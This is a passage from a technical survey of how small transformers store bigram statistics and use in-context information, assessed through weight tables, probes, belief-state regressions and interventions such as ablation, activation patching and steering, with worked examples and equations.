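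Im and colleagues couldn't compare Pythia-1.4B's weights directly with the theory's predictions because the model has embeddings and feed-forward layers. Instead, they ran each token through the model on its own and compared the similarities between tokens at every layer with the predicted ones. The match was strong early in training, then weakened, starting with the lower layers. Removing the feed-forward output made little difference except in the first layer, where Chang and Bergen also found the largest share of their bigram weights. The small model of Bietti and colleagues also showed that a target that fits early in training can become a poor description later.

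### Does a readable table amount to understanding?

Elhage and colleagues extended the table approach to one-layer models without feed-forward layers. Besides the direct path, each attention head has two tables over pairs of tokens. One gives the attention score between a current token and an earlier one, and the other gives the effect of an attended token on the next-token scores. Together, the tables show patterns such as "keep ... in mind", where an earlier "keep" and a current "in" raise the score of "mind". Elhage and colleagues argue that no mystery remains about the algorithm, though the tables are far too large for anyone to hold in their head. They compare this to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database.

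The tables are large, and summaries only partly solve this problem. For example, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of a head's second table to measure whether the head copies tokens, and 10 of 12 heads in one model appeared to do so. But a table whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower some tokens' own scores.

A more serious objection is that an entry can't be interpreted alone. Attention weights must sum to one, so more attention to one earlier token means less to the others. Suppose the current token is d, and a head gives an earlier a an attention score of 10 and an earlier b a score of 0. Attending fully to b raises c's output score by 3, and attending to a does nothing. If the head can attend only to b, c gains 3 points. If an a is also present, the weight on b falls below 0.0001 and the gain almost disappears. The tables contain the pattern "b ... d c", but whether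 it matters depends on how often a and b appear together in the data. With two heads, this effect even lets a one-layer model respond to whether exactly one of two conditions holds, which no sum of separate table entries can do.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a note that attention depends on all the available tokens. The best reply is that this is a problem only for reading the tables one entry at a time, because the tables as a whole still determine the model's output for any sequence once the softmax is included. A description that doesn't depend on typical data also has an advantage on unusual inputs, where a summary of typical behavior may fail.

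The tables can also reveal mistakes. A head stores its attention scores and its effects on the output separately, so a head that supports both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also support "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such combinations in the weights.

The objection about competition mostly does not apply to stored bigrams, because the direct path and a linear feed-forward layer add the same amounts to the next-token scores after *a* whatever came before it. Other components can still outweigh them. A nonlinear feed-forward layer is harder to read because its response to *a* can change with what attention has added to the residual stream. Running the embedding of *a* through the layer without attention's contribution gives a readable table, but the layer may respond differently to *a* in the middle of a sequence.

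## Probing for information taken from the context

Weights can store a bigram table but not what happened in the present sequence, so a researcher looking for context information has to probe vectors recorded while the model processes a sequence. A successful probe may be detecting the identity of one earlier token, the frequency of each token so far, the frequency of each pair, or an inference about the source of the sequence. The table compares these four kinds of information for three sequences. Its last row uses the two Markov chains from earlier, where chain 1 mostly moves two places forward and chain 2 mostly moves one.

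| | a b c d a | a c b d a | a a b c d a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | d | d | d |
| Frequency of a | 2 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 3 in 6 |
| Tokens that followed an earlier a | b | c | a and b |
| Odds of chain 2 against chain 1 | 1,296 to 1 | 1 to 6 | 1,296 to 1 |

The first two sequences differ only in their pairs and in what those pairs imply about the chain. The extra a in the third sequence changes the token and pair frequencies but not the odds, because both chains repeat a token with probability 0.1. Comparing a probe's outputs on sequences like these can show which kind of information the probe detects.

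A high probe score alone can't show that the model has information about token pairs, because single-token frequencies may be enough to produce it. A token that is common in a sequence is usually also common after a particular token, so single-token frequencies partly predict pair frequencies. Randomly drawn chains also differ in their long-run token frequencies, so a probe could identify the chain without using any pairs. A probe for pair frequencies should therefore beat a guess based on single-token frequencies, and a probe for the chain should beat a classifier that uses only those frequencies.

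### Why averaging loses the pairs

After layer 1, the residual stream at each position contains the current token and a copy of the previous one. If a head in layer 2 attends evenly to all these positions, its output contains only single-token frequencies, even though each position contains a pair.

To prove this, let $x_i$ be a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Any linear embedding of a token and its predecessor has the form $U x_{i-1} + V x_i + c$, for some matrices $U$ and $V$ and a constant vector $c$. The average over a sequence of $n$ tokens is

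$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\big(U x_{i-1} + V x_i + c\big) = U\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i\right) + V\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} x_i\right) + c .$$

The first bracket contains the token frequencies without the last token, and the second contains them without the first token. Neither depends on which tokens are next to each other. If two sequences have the same token counts and the same first and last tokens, their averages are equal for every choice of $U$, $V$ and $c$.

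The sequences "a b c d a" and "a c b d a" meet these conditions. Both brackets are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for both sequences, although b follows a in one and c follows a in the other. No probe on the average, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two sequences, and neither can any later layer that receives only this average and the current token.

The proof is exact only without layer normalization. Normalization divides each vector by its size, which can depend on how the two token vectors overlap, so some information about pairs could remain after the averaging. A model can preserve much more of this information by changing the attention weights or by making the embedding nonlinear.

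### Matching on the current token

A statistical induction head keeps the linear embedding but changes the weights. Let $\mu$ be the current token, $n_\mu$ the number of earlier occurrences of $\mu$, and $m_{\tau\mu}$ the number of times $\tau$ followed one of them. If the head attends equally to the positions whose predecessor was $\mu$ and ignores the rest, the part of its output that comes from $V$ is

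$$\frac{1}{n_\mu} \sum_{i:\, s_{i-1} = \mu} V x_i = V \left(\frac{m_{\tau\mu}}{n_\mu}\right)_{\tau} .$$

The last bracket gives each token's share of all the tokens that followed $\mu$. In "a b d a b c a c d a", b followed a twice and c followed it once, so the head returns two thirds b and one third c.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a construction with three blocks in the residual stream, each with one entry per token. The embedding fills the first block with the current token. The layer 1 head copies the previous token into the second block. The layer 2 head compares the first block at the current position with the second block at every earlier position, then writes the average of the tokens at the matching positions into the third block. A linear probe for pair frequencies can read the third block directly.

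Trained models reach this solution suddenly. In the study's main experiments, each sequence came from a new random chain with two or three states. Two-layer models at first gave every token the same probability, then spent a long time on a plateau where they predicted from single-token frequencies. Their loss dropped again when they began to use pairs of tokens, which one-layer models never learned to do. Varre et al. (2025) argue in *Learning In-Context n-Grams with Transformers* that such plateaus occur because solutions that use a shorter context than the data requires are nearly stationary points of the training loss, where gradient descent moves slowly.

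A probe fitted during the plateau can therefore recover single-token frequencies well but little about pairs, even though the model will soon count pairs well. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* also found that the plateau was much shorter when the training chains made single-token frequencies uninformative. Shortly before the final drop, the first layer began to favor positions an odd number of steps back, though only the previous position is useful. A probe on the first attention output might then find the token three positions back. That signal would be a side effect of training, not part of the finished mechanism.

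The average in a statistical induction head doesn't reflect the number of matches. The output is entirely b whether b followed the only earlier a or all ten earlier occurrences of a. The best prediction comes from 2-Gen, the predictor that counts pairs within the sequence, which gives b a probability of $2/5 = 0.4$ in the first case and $11/14 \approx 0.79$ in the second. A model that adjusts for the number of matches has to get the count some other way. Imperfect matching could help, because the total weight on the matching positions then depends on their share of the sequence.

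### Probing for frequencies and counts

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, probed for both frequencies and counts. They generated their data with random finite automata, which are machines that move between states and write one symbol with each move. Each automaton had up to 12 states, and each state had one to four possible moves, all equally likely. A problem consisted of 10 to 20 strings from one automaton and averaged about 382 symbols. They trained ten architectures on this task, including transformers, LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) and newer alternatives such as Mamba and RetNet. The test problems came from automata that the models had not seen in training.

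Akyürek and colleagues recorded the output of each layer at randomly chosen positions. A probe received one of these vectors and a query token, and predicted how often the query token had followed the most recent tokens earlier in the problem. At the end of "a b c d a", for example, the query b has a count of 1 and a frequency of 1, because b followed the only earlier a. They also used single-token versions of these labels and versions that match the last two tokens, and left out combinations that had not yet occurred.

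The probe was a small neural network with a hidden layer. Its input included the entry-by-entry product of the query's vector and the recorded vector, so it could look up an answer that depends on the query, but its success doesn't show that the frequencies are linearly decodable. Akyürek and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every layer and reported the best one. They compared trained architectures with each other, not with untrained copies, so the results are better evidence about differences between architectures than about what training added.

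All the architectures encoded single-token frequencies with fairly low error, and transformers did slightly better than the rest. Transformers did clearly better on the frequencies of pairs and triples, and larger transformers generally did better on triples. When the labels were counts instead of frequencies, this advantage disappeared.

Akyürek and colleagues don't explain the difference, but softmax attention suggests a reason. A matching head divides by the number of matches, so its output contains the frequency and not the count. Several of the other architectures update a running memory by adding to it:

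$$S_i = \lambda S_{i-1} + k_i^\top v_i .$$

If $k_i$ encodes the previous token, $v_i$ encodes the current one, and $\lambda$ is 1, then $S_i$ is a table of pair counts. If $\lambda$ is below 1, older pairs count for less. It is therefore natural for these models to store counts, while frequencies require a further division.

The scoring may have contributed too. The probes minimized squared error, but Akyürek and colleagues scored them by relative error, $|\hat y - y|/y$. Predicting 3 for a count of 1 and predicting 52 for a count of 50 both give a squared error of 4, but the relative errors are 200 percent and 4 percent. Relative error therefore depends heavily on rare combinations, which the fitting did not emphasize.

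The models' predictions also suggest that frequencies mattered more than counts. Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of several simpler predictors, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Two of the simpler predictors were small networks that received only statistics of single tokens, pairs and triples from the sequence, one as counts and the other as frequencies.

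| Compared with the 12-layer transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
| Small network given frequencies | 0.16 |
| Triple statistics of the sequence | 0.21 |
| Automaton inferred from the sequence | 0.31 |
| True next-token probabilities | 0.36 |

The network that received frequencies was the closest match of all the predictors. A two-layer transformer was closer to the pair statistics (0.20) than to the triple statistics (0.25). Transformers of different depths may therefore need different probe labels, even when trained on the same data.

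Attention patterns supported the same account. In an 8-layer transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, which together gave each position a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent tokens. Adding fixed heads of this kind to other architectures improved their performance on the automaton task. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7 percent in 340-million-parameter models of ordinary text.

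Another probe received vectors from two positions and predicted whether the automaton had been in the same state at both. It also worked best on transformers. However, the last few symbols often reveal the state, so a model that only kept track of recent symbols could do well on this probe without inferring the automaton. A baseline with only the last two or three tokens as input could test this explanation. Two other results also suggest that the transformers had not inferred the automaton. The layer 5 head did not seem to favor tokens that came from the same state, and the model's predictions were closer to triple statistics than to the predictions of an inferred automaton.

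### Averaging nonlinear pair codes

Making the embedding nonlinear also gets around the averaging proof. Suppose the stream has one indicator for a as the previous token, $u_a$, and one for b as the current token, $v_b$. The neuron

$$\max(0,\; u_a + v_b - 1)$$

is active only at positions where b follows a. Its average is 0.25 over the four pairs of "a b c d a" and 0 over those of "a c b d a". The head in layer 2 can now attend evenly to the entire sequence without losing this information, because layer 1 encoded the pair before the averaging.

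With one such neuron per pair, the average would be a full table of pair frequencies. Four tokens have 16 pairs and ten tokens have 100. A model trained on a few chains may need far less, because identifying the chain doesn't require the full table. The log-probability of chain $k$, apart from a constant, is

$$\log p_k(s_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \log T^{(k)}_{s_i s_{i-1}} ,$$

so every pair simply adds its own term. For chains 1 and 2, it's enough to give each move of one place a code of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, each move of two places a code of $-1.79$, and any other move a code of 0. The average is 1.79 for "a b c d a" and $-0.45$ for "a c b d a". Multiplying by the four moves gives 7.17 and $-1.79$, the logarithms of the odds in the opening table. One number can therefore summarize everything a sequence reveals about which of the two chains produced it.

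This is close to what Gibson and colleagues found in two-layer transformers that had memorized their training chains. Their chains had ten states, and the vectors had 64 entries. They describe the mechanism as

$$\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The first feed-forward layer computes the pair code $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages the codes into the task vector $\varphi_n$. The second feed-forward layer, $\psi$, combines this vector with the current state to predict the next state.

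To trace this route, they replaced the information on one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. A few connections reproduced most of the behavior of the model trained on 32 chains. Models trained on 64 or 128 chains needed many more connections, so the simple formula describes them less completely.

The attention weights of the second layer distinguish this mechanism from a statistical induction head. Gibson and colleagues measured the total weight on positions that immediately follow earlier occurrences of the current state. At the end of "a b c d a", only position 2 qualifies, so a perfect induction head scores 1 and a head with even attention scores 0.2. They also measured the effective number of positions attended to, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the weights. In the same example, this number is 1 for the induction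 head and 5 for even attention. In the memorizing networks, the total weight on the qualifying positions stayed low and the effective number of positions stayed high. The first-layer head attended to the previous state in both mechanisms, so a successful probe for the previous state can't distinguish between them.

The number of training chains, $K$, affects which mechanism a network learns, and the boundary near 94 chains depends on which mechanism develops faster. Giving the second feed-forward layer the true chain during training raised the boundary about tenfold, and slowing the growth of attention to the previous state roughly doubled it. Above the boundary, networks later switched from an induction head to memorizing only if $K$ was below about 7,000. That figure is extrapolated, and a second method gave about 5,000.

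A model that averages over its context hasn't necessarily memorized its chains. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend evenly and made the vectors wide enough to hold about 100 pair frequencies, models trained on many chains learned to predict new ones by counting pairs. So finding pair frequencies in the second attention output isn't enough to identify an induction head.

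### What the task vector contains

Gibson and colleagues first tested whether the task vectors of different chains clustered separately. They recorded the output of the second attention layer at the last position of many sequences and plotted it in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep nearby points together. Early in training, the points from different chains formed diffuse clouds. Later they separated into one cluster per chain, in models with up to 128 chains. The plots show that sequences from the same chain produced similar vectors, but not what those vectors contain, because averages of pair frequencies would also form clusters.

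To measure how much the vectors revealed about the chain, Gibson and colleagues estimated their mutual information:

$$I(k;\varphi) = H(\varphi) - H(\varphi \mid k).$$

The mutual information between the vector and the chain is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With $K$ equally likely chains, it can't exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains. The estimate rose toward this maximum during training.

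They calculated the estimate from the model's pair codes instead of from recorded task vectors. First they ran every possible two-state sequence through the network to obtain the codes, which form the columns of a matrix $\Lambda$. If $p^{(k)}$ is the list of pair probabilities under chain $k$, the average of $N$ codes has

$$\text{mean } \Lambda p^{(k)}, \qquad \text{covariance } \frac{1}{N}\,\Lambda\big(\mathrm{diag}(p^{(k)}) - p^{(k)} p^{(k)\top}\big)\Lambda^\top .$$

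Gibson and colleagues set $N$ to 128 and treated each chain's vectors as a normal distribution with this mean and covariance. Longer sequences make these distributions narrower, so the chains are easier to distinguish. The formula assumes that successive pairs are independent, which is only approximately true in a Markov chain. They also left out the model with 64 chains because its estimate fell late in training, probably as an artifact of the number of dimensions they kept. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact values.

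Mutual information doesn't depend on how the vector encodes the chain. A vector could determine the chain in a form that no linear probe could decode. It could also contain all the pair frequencies, which would identify the chain after enough states. Gibson and colleagues used linear decoders to test whether the vectors mainly encoded the chain or the pair statistics.

Apart from the term for the first state, the log-probability of each chain is a linear function of the pair counts. At a fixed sequence length, a linear decoder could therefore identify the chain from a vector that contained only pair frequencies. If both decoders do well, their scores aren't enough to determine which information the model was trained to keep.

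The chain decoder predicted which training chain had generated each sequence, so its best possible output was the probability of each chain given the vector. The decoder for pair statistics used sequences from new chains. On sequences from the training chains, it could have succeeded without any direct record of pairs, because knowing the chain is enough to predict most of the pair statistics.

Gibson and colleagues then set two reference points for each decoder. They trained a simple model that averages pair codes to make the chain as easy to decode as possible, and another one to do the same for pair statistics. They also fitted each decoder to the vectors optimized for the other label. The relative loss is

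$$\tilde L = \frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{best}}}{L_{\text{cross}} - L_{\text{best}}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{best}}$ is the loss on vectors optimized for the label and $L_{\text{cross}}$ is the loss on vectors optimized for the other label. A value of 0 means that the transformer's vector is as good as one built for the purpose. A value of 1 means that it does no better than a vector built for something else.

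The relative loss for pair statistics was above 1 at every vector size and number of chains tested, while the relative loss for chain identity was below 1 when the number of chains was small enough for the vector size. This is good evidence that these models' vectors encoded probabilities over chains instead of a general table of pairs. The evidence is weaker for larger numbers of chains, where the transformer's vectors were no better for decoding the chain than vectors optimized for pair statistics.

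The two kinds of information also become harder to separate as $K$ grows. The odds between two chains are a single number, from which we can learn little about the 16 pair frequencies in the four-token example. The odds among more than 100 random ten-state chains would generally be enough to work out all 100 pair frequencies, if the vector could hold the odds precisely.

### Replacing the task vector

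To test whether the model uses the task vector, Gibson and colleagues moved it from one sequence to another. They ran the model on one batch of sequences and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. Then they ran it on a second batch and replaced that layer's outputs with the saved ones. Everything else came from the second batch, including the information about the current state.

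Suppose the model reads "a b c d a" and receives a task vector from a long sequence generated by chain 1. It should still predict what follows a, but using chain 1's table, so the most likely next token should change from b to c. Even if the chain 1 sequence ended in d, the prediction should be the same, because the second feed-forward layer gets the current token by a separate route.

The results agreed with this prediction. In a model with 128 training chains, the altered predictions were close to those of a version of 2-Mem that took its chain probabilities from the first sequence and its current state from the second. A similar replacement worked in networks that identified the chain from single-token frequencies alone, where the task vector was the output of the first attention layer.

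This experiment gives much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a successful probe would. But because it replaces the whole vector, it doesn't show whether the second feed-forward layer used encoded chain probabilities or computed them from pair statistics. The decoders help with that question, but they show only what is linearly readable.

### Belief states

A chain stays the same throughout a sequence, but in other data the hidden source changes during the sequence, and a good predictor has to keep updating its beliefs. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent these beliefs. Its sequences came from hidden Markov models, and the probe's labels were an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state.

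Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs produced by all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and recorded its final residual stream, a vector of 64 entries, for every possible input sequence. They fitted an ordinary linear regression from these vectors to the correct beliefs. The predicted points reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.02 in probability.

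Shai and colleagues ran three controls:

- They repeated the regression at several points in training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell as the model's predictions improved.
- They fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the other 80 percent. The error barely changed.
- They shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences. The regression then placed every point near the center of the triangle.

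The training comparison is the most informative control, because it shows that the fit depends on what the model has learned. The held-out test rules out less. The regression has only 195 parameters, so overfitting was unlikely with many input sequences. Many inputs also share their last several tokens and have almost the same belief, so the held-out inputs were similar to those used for fitting. Shuffling is also less informative because, as noted earlier, it can't detect a probe that relies only on information in the tokens.

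Even the fractal could come from a simple function. Give the three tokens the corners of a triangle, $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_C$, and take a sum over recent tokens in which each step back counts half as much:

$$y_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k \ge 0} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k} v_{x_{t-k}} .$$

The possible values of $y_t$ form a fractal, the Sierpiński triangle. An attention head whose weights fall steadily with distance could compute this sum without representing beliefs about hidden states. The beliefs for Mess3 form a different shape, and the small regression error is better evidence than the appearance of a fractal. But it would take a regression on the last few tokens to show how much of that accuracy requires more than a weighted sum.

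The later tests in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* included this control, and on other small hidden Markov models the last four tokens predicted beliefs at least as well as a trained transformer's vectors did. An accurate linear map to beliefs therefore doesn't, on its own, show that a transformer learned to compute them. These results don't refute the finding for Mess3, because Mess3 is a different process and its fit improved with training.

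Shai and colleagues' second process is harder to explain by recent tokens alone. It repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A linear function of the first two bits can't compute the third, for the same reason that no linear probe could detect whether two tokens were equal. The observer must also work out where each group of three begins. The process has five hidden states, and an observer can arrive at 36 different beliefs about them.

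Some of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next token. For example, an observer may know that the next bit is the first of a group, or that it is the second and the first was 0. The next bit is random in both cases, but the observer will need the distinction later. If the transformer kept only its next-token predictions, a probe could not distinguish these beliefs.

Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of beliefs with the distances between the corresponding points in their regression. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for most of the variation, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, while distances between next-token predictions had an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The transformer's vectors therefore contained information about the future beyond the next token.

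This result came from combining the residual streams of all layers into one long vector. The beliefs were not well represented in any single layer, including the final one. The final layer only needs to support the next prediction, so it may lose distinctions that earlier layers preserved, as happened with the previous token in Kim's transformers. The regression shows that the information was spread across layers, but it doesn't show that any component could read the full belief linearly, because each component reads the residual stream at a single depth. The longer vector also gives the regression more inputs, so the right control would be the same combination of layers from an untrained model.

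The trained models represent the beliefs linearly, but the task does not require this. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also note that they did not test whether their transformers update beliefs by Bayes' rule. A regression can show that a vector agrees with the right belief at each position, but not how the model computed that vector.

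*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) ran a similar test on more realistic text, with eight hidden states arranged in a ring. Ridge regression on the best layer reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 on new documents. Its top prediction for the current state was right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for an ideal observer. A control model had a low $R^2$ but still identified the state more often than chance. According to the study, this is because the state becomes nearly certain after enough tokens from it, even for a model that has learned nothing about the ring. Accuracy on the current state is therefore a poor test of belief tracking. Positions soon after a change of state are more informative, because the correct belief is still divided among several states.

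## Deciding whether a prediction came from stored bigrams or from context

A probe can find information that has no effect on the prediction, such as the leftover copy of d at the final a in "a b c d a". This happens when no later component reads the information's direction, or when one reads it but gives it almost no weight.

It can be hard to tell from a probe alone whether a prediction came from stored bigrams or from context. Zhao and colleagues trained probes on Llama3-8B to detect conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, and others to predict which of the two the model would follow in its answer. Conflicts were easiest to detect at layers 13 and 14, while the probes predicting the model's choice improved up to layer 16. This order is consistent with the model first detecting a conflict and then choosing a source. But the researchers only read the vectors and never changed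 them. The probes might have detected, for example, how familiar the subject of the question was, and familiarity could affect the answer by another route.

### How stored and context scores add up

Both sources usually contribute to the same prediction. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, chose weights by hand for a two-layer transformer with an induction head and a feed-forward layer that stores the bigram table. When attention is sharp and the sequence doesn't begin with the current token $q$, the score of token $v$ is approximately

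$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi_b(v \mid q) + \tau\, r_v , \qquad r_v = \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')} .$$

Here $f(v)$ is the number of times $v$ has followed $q$ in the sequence, so $r_v$ is its share of all the successors of $q$. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the copying. It follows that b beats c after a when

$$\tau\,(r_b - r_c) > \log \frac{\pi_b(c \mid a)}{\pi_b(b \mid a)} = \ln 6 \approx 1.79 .$$

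If b is the only token that has followed a, $r_b - r_c$ is 1, and $\tau$ has to pass the same threshold as the boost to b in the first worked example. At $\tau = 3$, b leads with 0.69.

The exact sequence "a b c d a" begins with a, so the induction head also finds the false match at position 1 mentioned earlier. Tokens a and b then each have a share of one half. Token b becomes more likely than c only when $\tau$ exceeds 3.58, and it still ties with a because the two have the same stored probability. Putting another token before the first a removes the false match, which the calculations below leave out.

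The model can also predict a stored answer because the context is split between different next tokens. Suppose $\tau = 2$ and the stored answer is c, which scores $-0.51$. If b always follows a in the sequence, b scores $-0.30$ and the model predicts b. If b and d each follow a half the time, b scores $-1.30$ and d scores $-0.61$, so the model predicts c, even though c has never followed a in the sequence.

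Wang and Sato use this competition to explain the behavior of a trained two-layer model. They trained it on pairs of capitals and countries, then gave it prompts in which one capital was followed sometimes by one unfamiliar partner and sometimes by another. The model tended to choose the more frequent partner, but it gave stored answers more often when the two were equally frequent, and also when nearly all the pairs were the same. The formula can produce the second effect if one partner's stored probability is so low that it remains less likely than the stored answer even when it is the only successor. This explanation is plausible but after the fact, and measuring $\tau$ and the stored probabilities in the trained model would test it better.

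Wang and Sato also conclude that stored knowledge can only suppress tokens in their model, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. This is true of the individual scores, but softmax makes the prediction depend only on the differences between them. Lowering b by 2.30 and c by 0.51 therefore favors c over b just as much as raising c by 1.79 would.

### Four ways to test use

Because the scores add, leaving out one source in the example shows its contribution. The table uses $\tau = 3$.

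| Scores used | b after "a b c d a" | c after "a b c d a" | c after "a c b d a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and context | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Stored only | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Context only | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.87 |

In "a b c d a", the model prefers b to c only because of the context. In "a c b d a", c is the top answer in every row. Tests of which source the model uses, like probes, therefore need sequences where the stored bigram and the context disagree, and they should also record probabilities or score differences.

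Researchers change a vector in a trained model and run the rest of the network. The simplest change is to set a component's output to zero, as Kim did with previous-token heads. If the prediction changes, it depended on something in that output. But zeroing also removes any constant part of the output that later layers rely on, so the change may have little to do with the information that the probe found.

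To test whether a component supplies stored bigram scores or context information, one can replace its output with the mean of its outputs over sequences that end in the same token. For sequences ending in a, this mean keeps any stored scores that the component always adds after a, while the differences between sequences average out. If b loses its advantage over c after the replacement, the component was delivering context information.

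A more specific test is to move an attention output from one sequence to another. For example, we can take the second attention output from "a d c b a", where d follows the first a, and insert it at the end of "a b c d a". If the prediction changes from b to d, the d must have come from the first sequence, because the stored bigrams favor c after a, and b follows the first a in the second sequence. Gibson and colleagues did this with task vectors. State forcing is similar but inserts a group's average vector.

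An exchange can also replace only part of a vector. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write this as

$$\hat h = A^{-1}\big((I - D)\,A\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,A\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

The matrix $A$ re-expresses the vector in new coordinates, and $D$ selects the coordinates to copy from the source. Because researchers fit $A$ so that the exchange produces the output they expect, they need to test it on new data, just as they would a probe. Nonlinear versions need more caution, since a sufficiently flexible map might make almost any algorithm appear to fit the network.

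The last method edits the vector along a direction associated with the label:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v .$$

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) did this with true and false statements in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In the middle and later layers of Llama3-8B, a linear classifier separated the two with over 95 percent accuracy. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, reduced the probability of the correct ending by more than a factor of four. The researchers then subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones and added three times the difference at layer 11. This tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences, which is better evidence that the model uses this difference than the classifier's accuracy is. Adding random vectors of the same length would show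 whether any change of that size has a similar effect.

The difference between two average vectors can be a better direction for editing than the probe's weights. Suppose the first entry of a vector is a signal plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. The signal affects only the first entry, so the difference between averages points along $(1, 0)$. An edit along the probe's direction would also change the second entry, which later layers may use for something else.

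### Redundancy and unnatural activations

A component can contribute to a prediction even if removing it leaves the top answer the same. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score of b, and the model gives b a probability of 0.98. Removing either head lowers this to 0.69, but b is still the top answer. Removing both lowers it to 0.10. Testing components one at a time would miss how much the model depends on this pair, but testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute, since even eight components have 255 combinations.

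A positive result can mislead too, because the changed vector may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Grant and colleagues give an example in which natural vectors fill a disk of radius 1. Combining the first entry of $(1, 0)$ with the second entry of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies 1.41 from the center and outside the disk. They prove that exchanging individual entries will eventually produce unnatural vectors for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes. In experiments, they found that three common methods moved vectors away from their natural distribution: adding average differences, rebuilding vectors with sparse autoencoders (which approximate a vector as a sum of a few learned directions), and fitted exchanges.

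Some of these departures are harmless. If the next matrix maps the unnatural part of the vector to zero, the output doesn't change. But an edit can mislead by activating a part of the network that normally does nothing. For example, a neuron might compute $\max(0, u - 2)$ and raise the score of b, while $u$ never exceeds 1 on real sequences. An edit that pushes $u$ to 3 would make the model predict b and appear to confirm that the model normally uses $u$ to predict b. Adding three times the difference between two averages, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, carries some risk of this.

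One check is to measure how far the edited vector is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analyzing reward models, calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the natural vectors vary in each direction:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)} .$$

By default, the library flags vectors with $D$ above 2. If a flagged vector changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference, it treats the change as potentially spurious. But the threshold should depend on the number of dimensions. Ordinary Gaussian vectors with 128 entries have a typical distance of about $\sqrt{128} \approx 11$, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost all of them. Comparing $D$ with the distances of unedited vectors from new sequences avoids this problem.

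### The noisy recall experiment

Chen and colleagues used removal to separate a stored prediction from a context prediction in a small transformer. They adapted the trigger data of Bietti and colleagues by adding a generic token to the 65 characters, which acts like "the" in English. All sequences share one trigger, but each has its own right answer, drawn uniformly from the characters. The token after each trigger is the right answer half the time and the generic token the other half. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token.

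The best possible prediction gives each of the two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the trained model came close to this. The output alone doesn't show whether the model stored the generic token's 0.5 or got it by counting the trigger's successors in the sequence, about half of which are the generic token.

The model had two layers, 256-entry vectors and a nonlinear feed-forward layer after each attention layer. When Chen and colleagues deleted the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the right answer rose to about 0.98. The model therefore needed that layer to predict the generic token, but the layer could still have been using context information from the attention output. A fixed readout helps to rule this out. With only the trigger's embedding as input, the layer scored the generic token above all others from early in training.

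The same readout gave the generic token a high score after every input token, including those that were never triggers. Training did not penalize this, because the loss covered only the prediction after the final trigger. The layer seems to have stored a general preference for the generic token rather than a bigram specific to the trigger.

The deletion improves the model only if we count the original answer as correct. On the training data, where the generic token is correct half the time, the loss would rise from 0.69 nats to at least 1.97.

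Deleting the first feed-forward layer had the opposite effect, making the model predict the generic token with high probability. That layer can't have stored the right answer, because the right answer changes with every sequence. The deletion probably disrupted the information that the second attention layer needs for retrieval.

#### Attention patterns

The first attention layer attended to the previous token. The second attended to positions where the right answer followed the trigger, and largely ignored positions where the generic token followed it. In Chen and colleagues' account, a position gets a high attention score if its copied predecessor is the trigger, but the score is lowered if the position holds the generic token. So the attention weights also store which token to ignore.

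This avoidance came from training on noisy data. A model trained without the generic token attended to whatever followed a trigger. After further training on noisy sequences, it attended mainly to correct answers.

#### Why the model learned the generic token first

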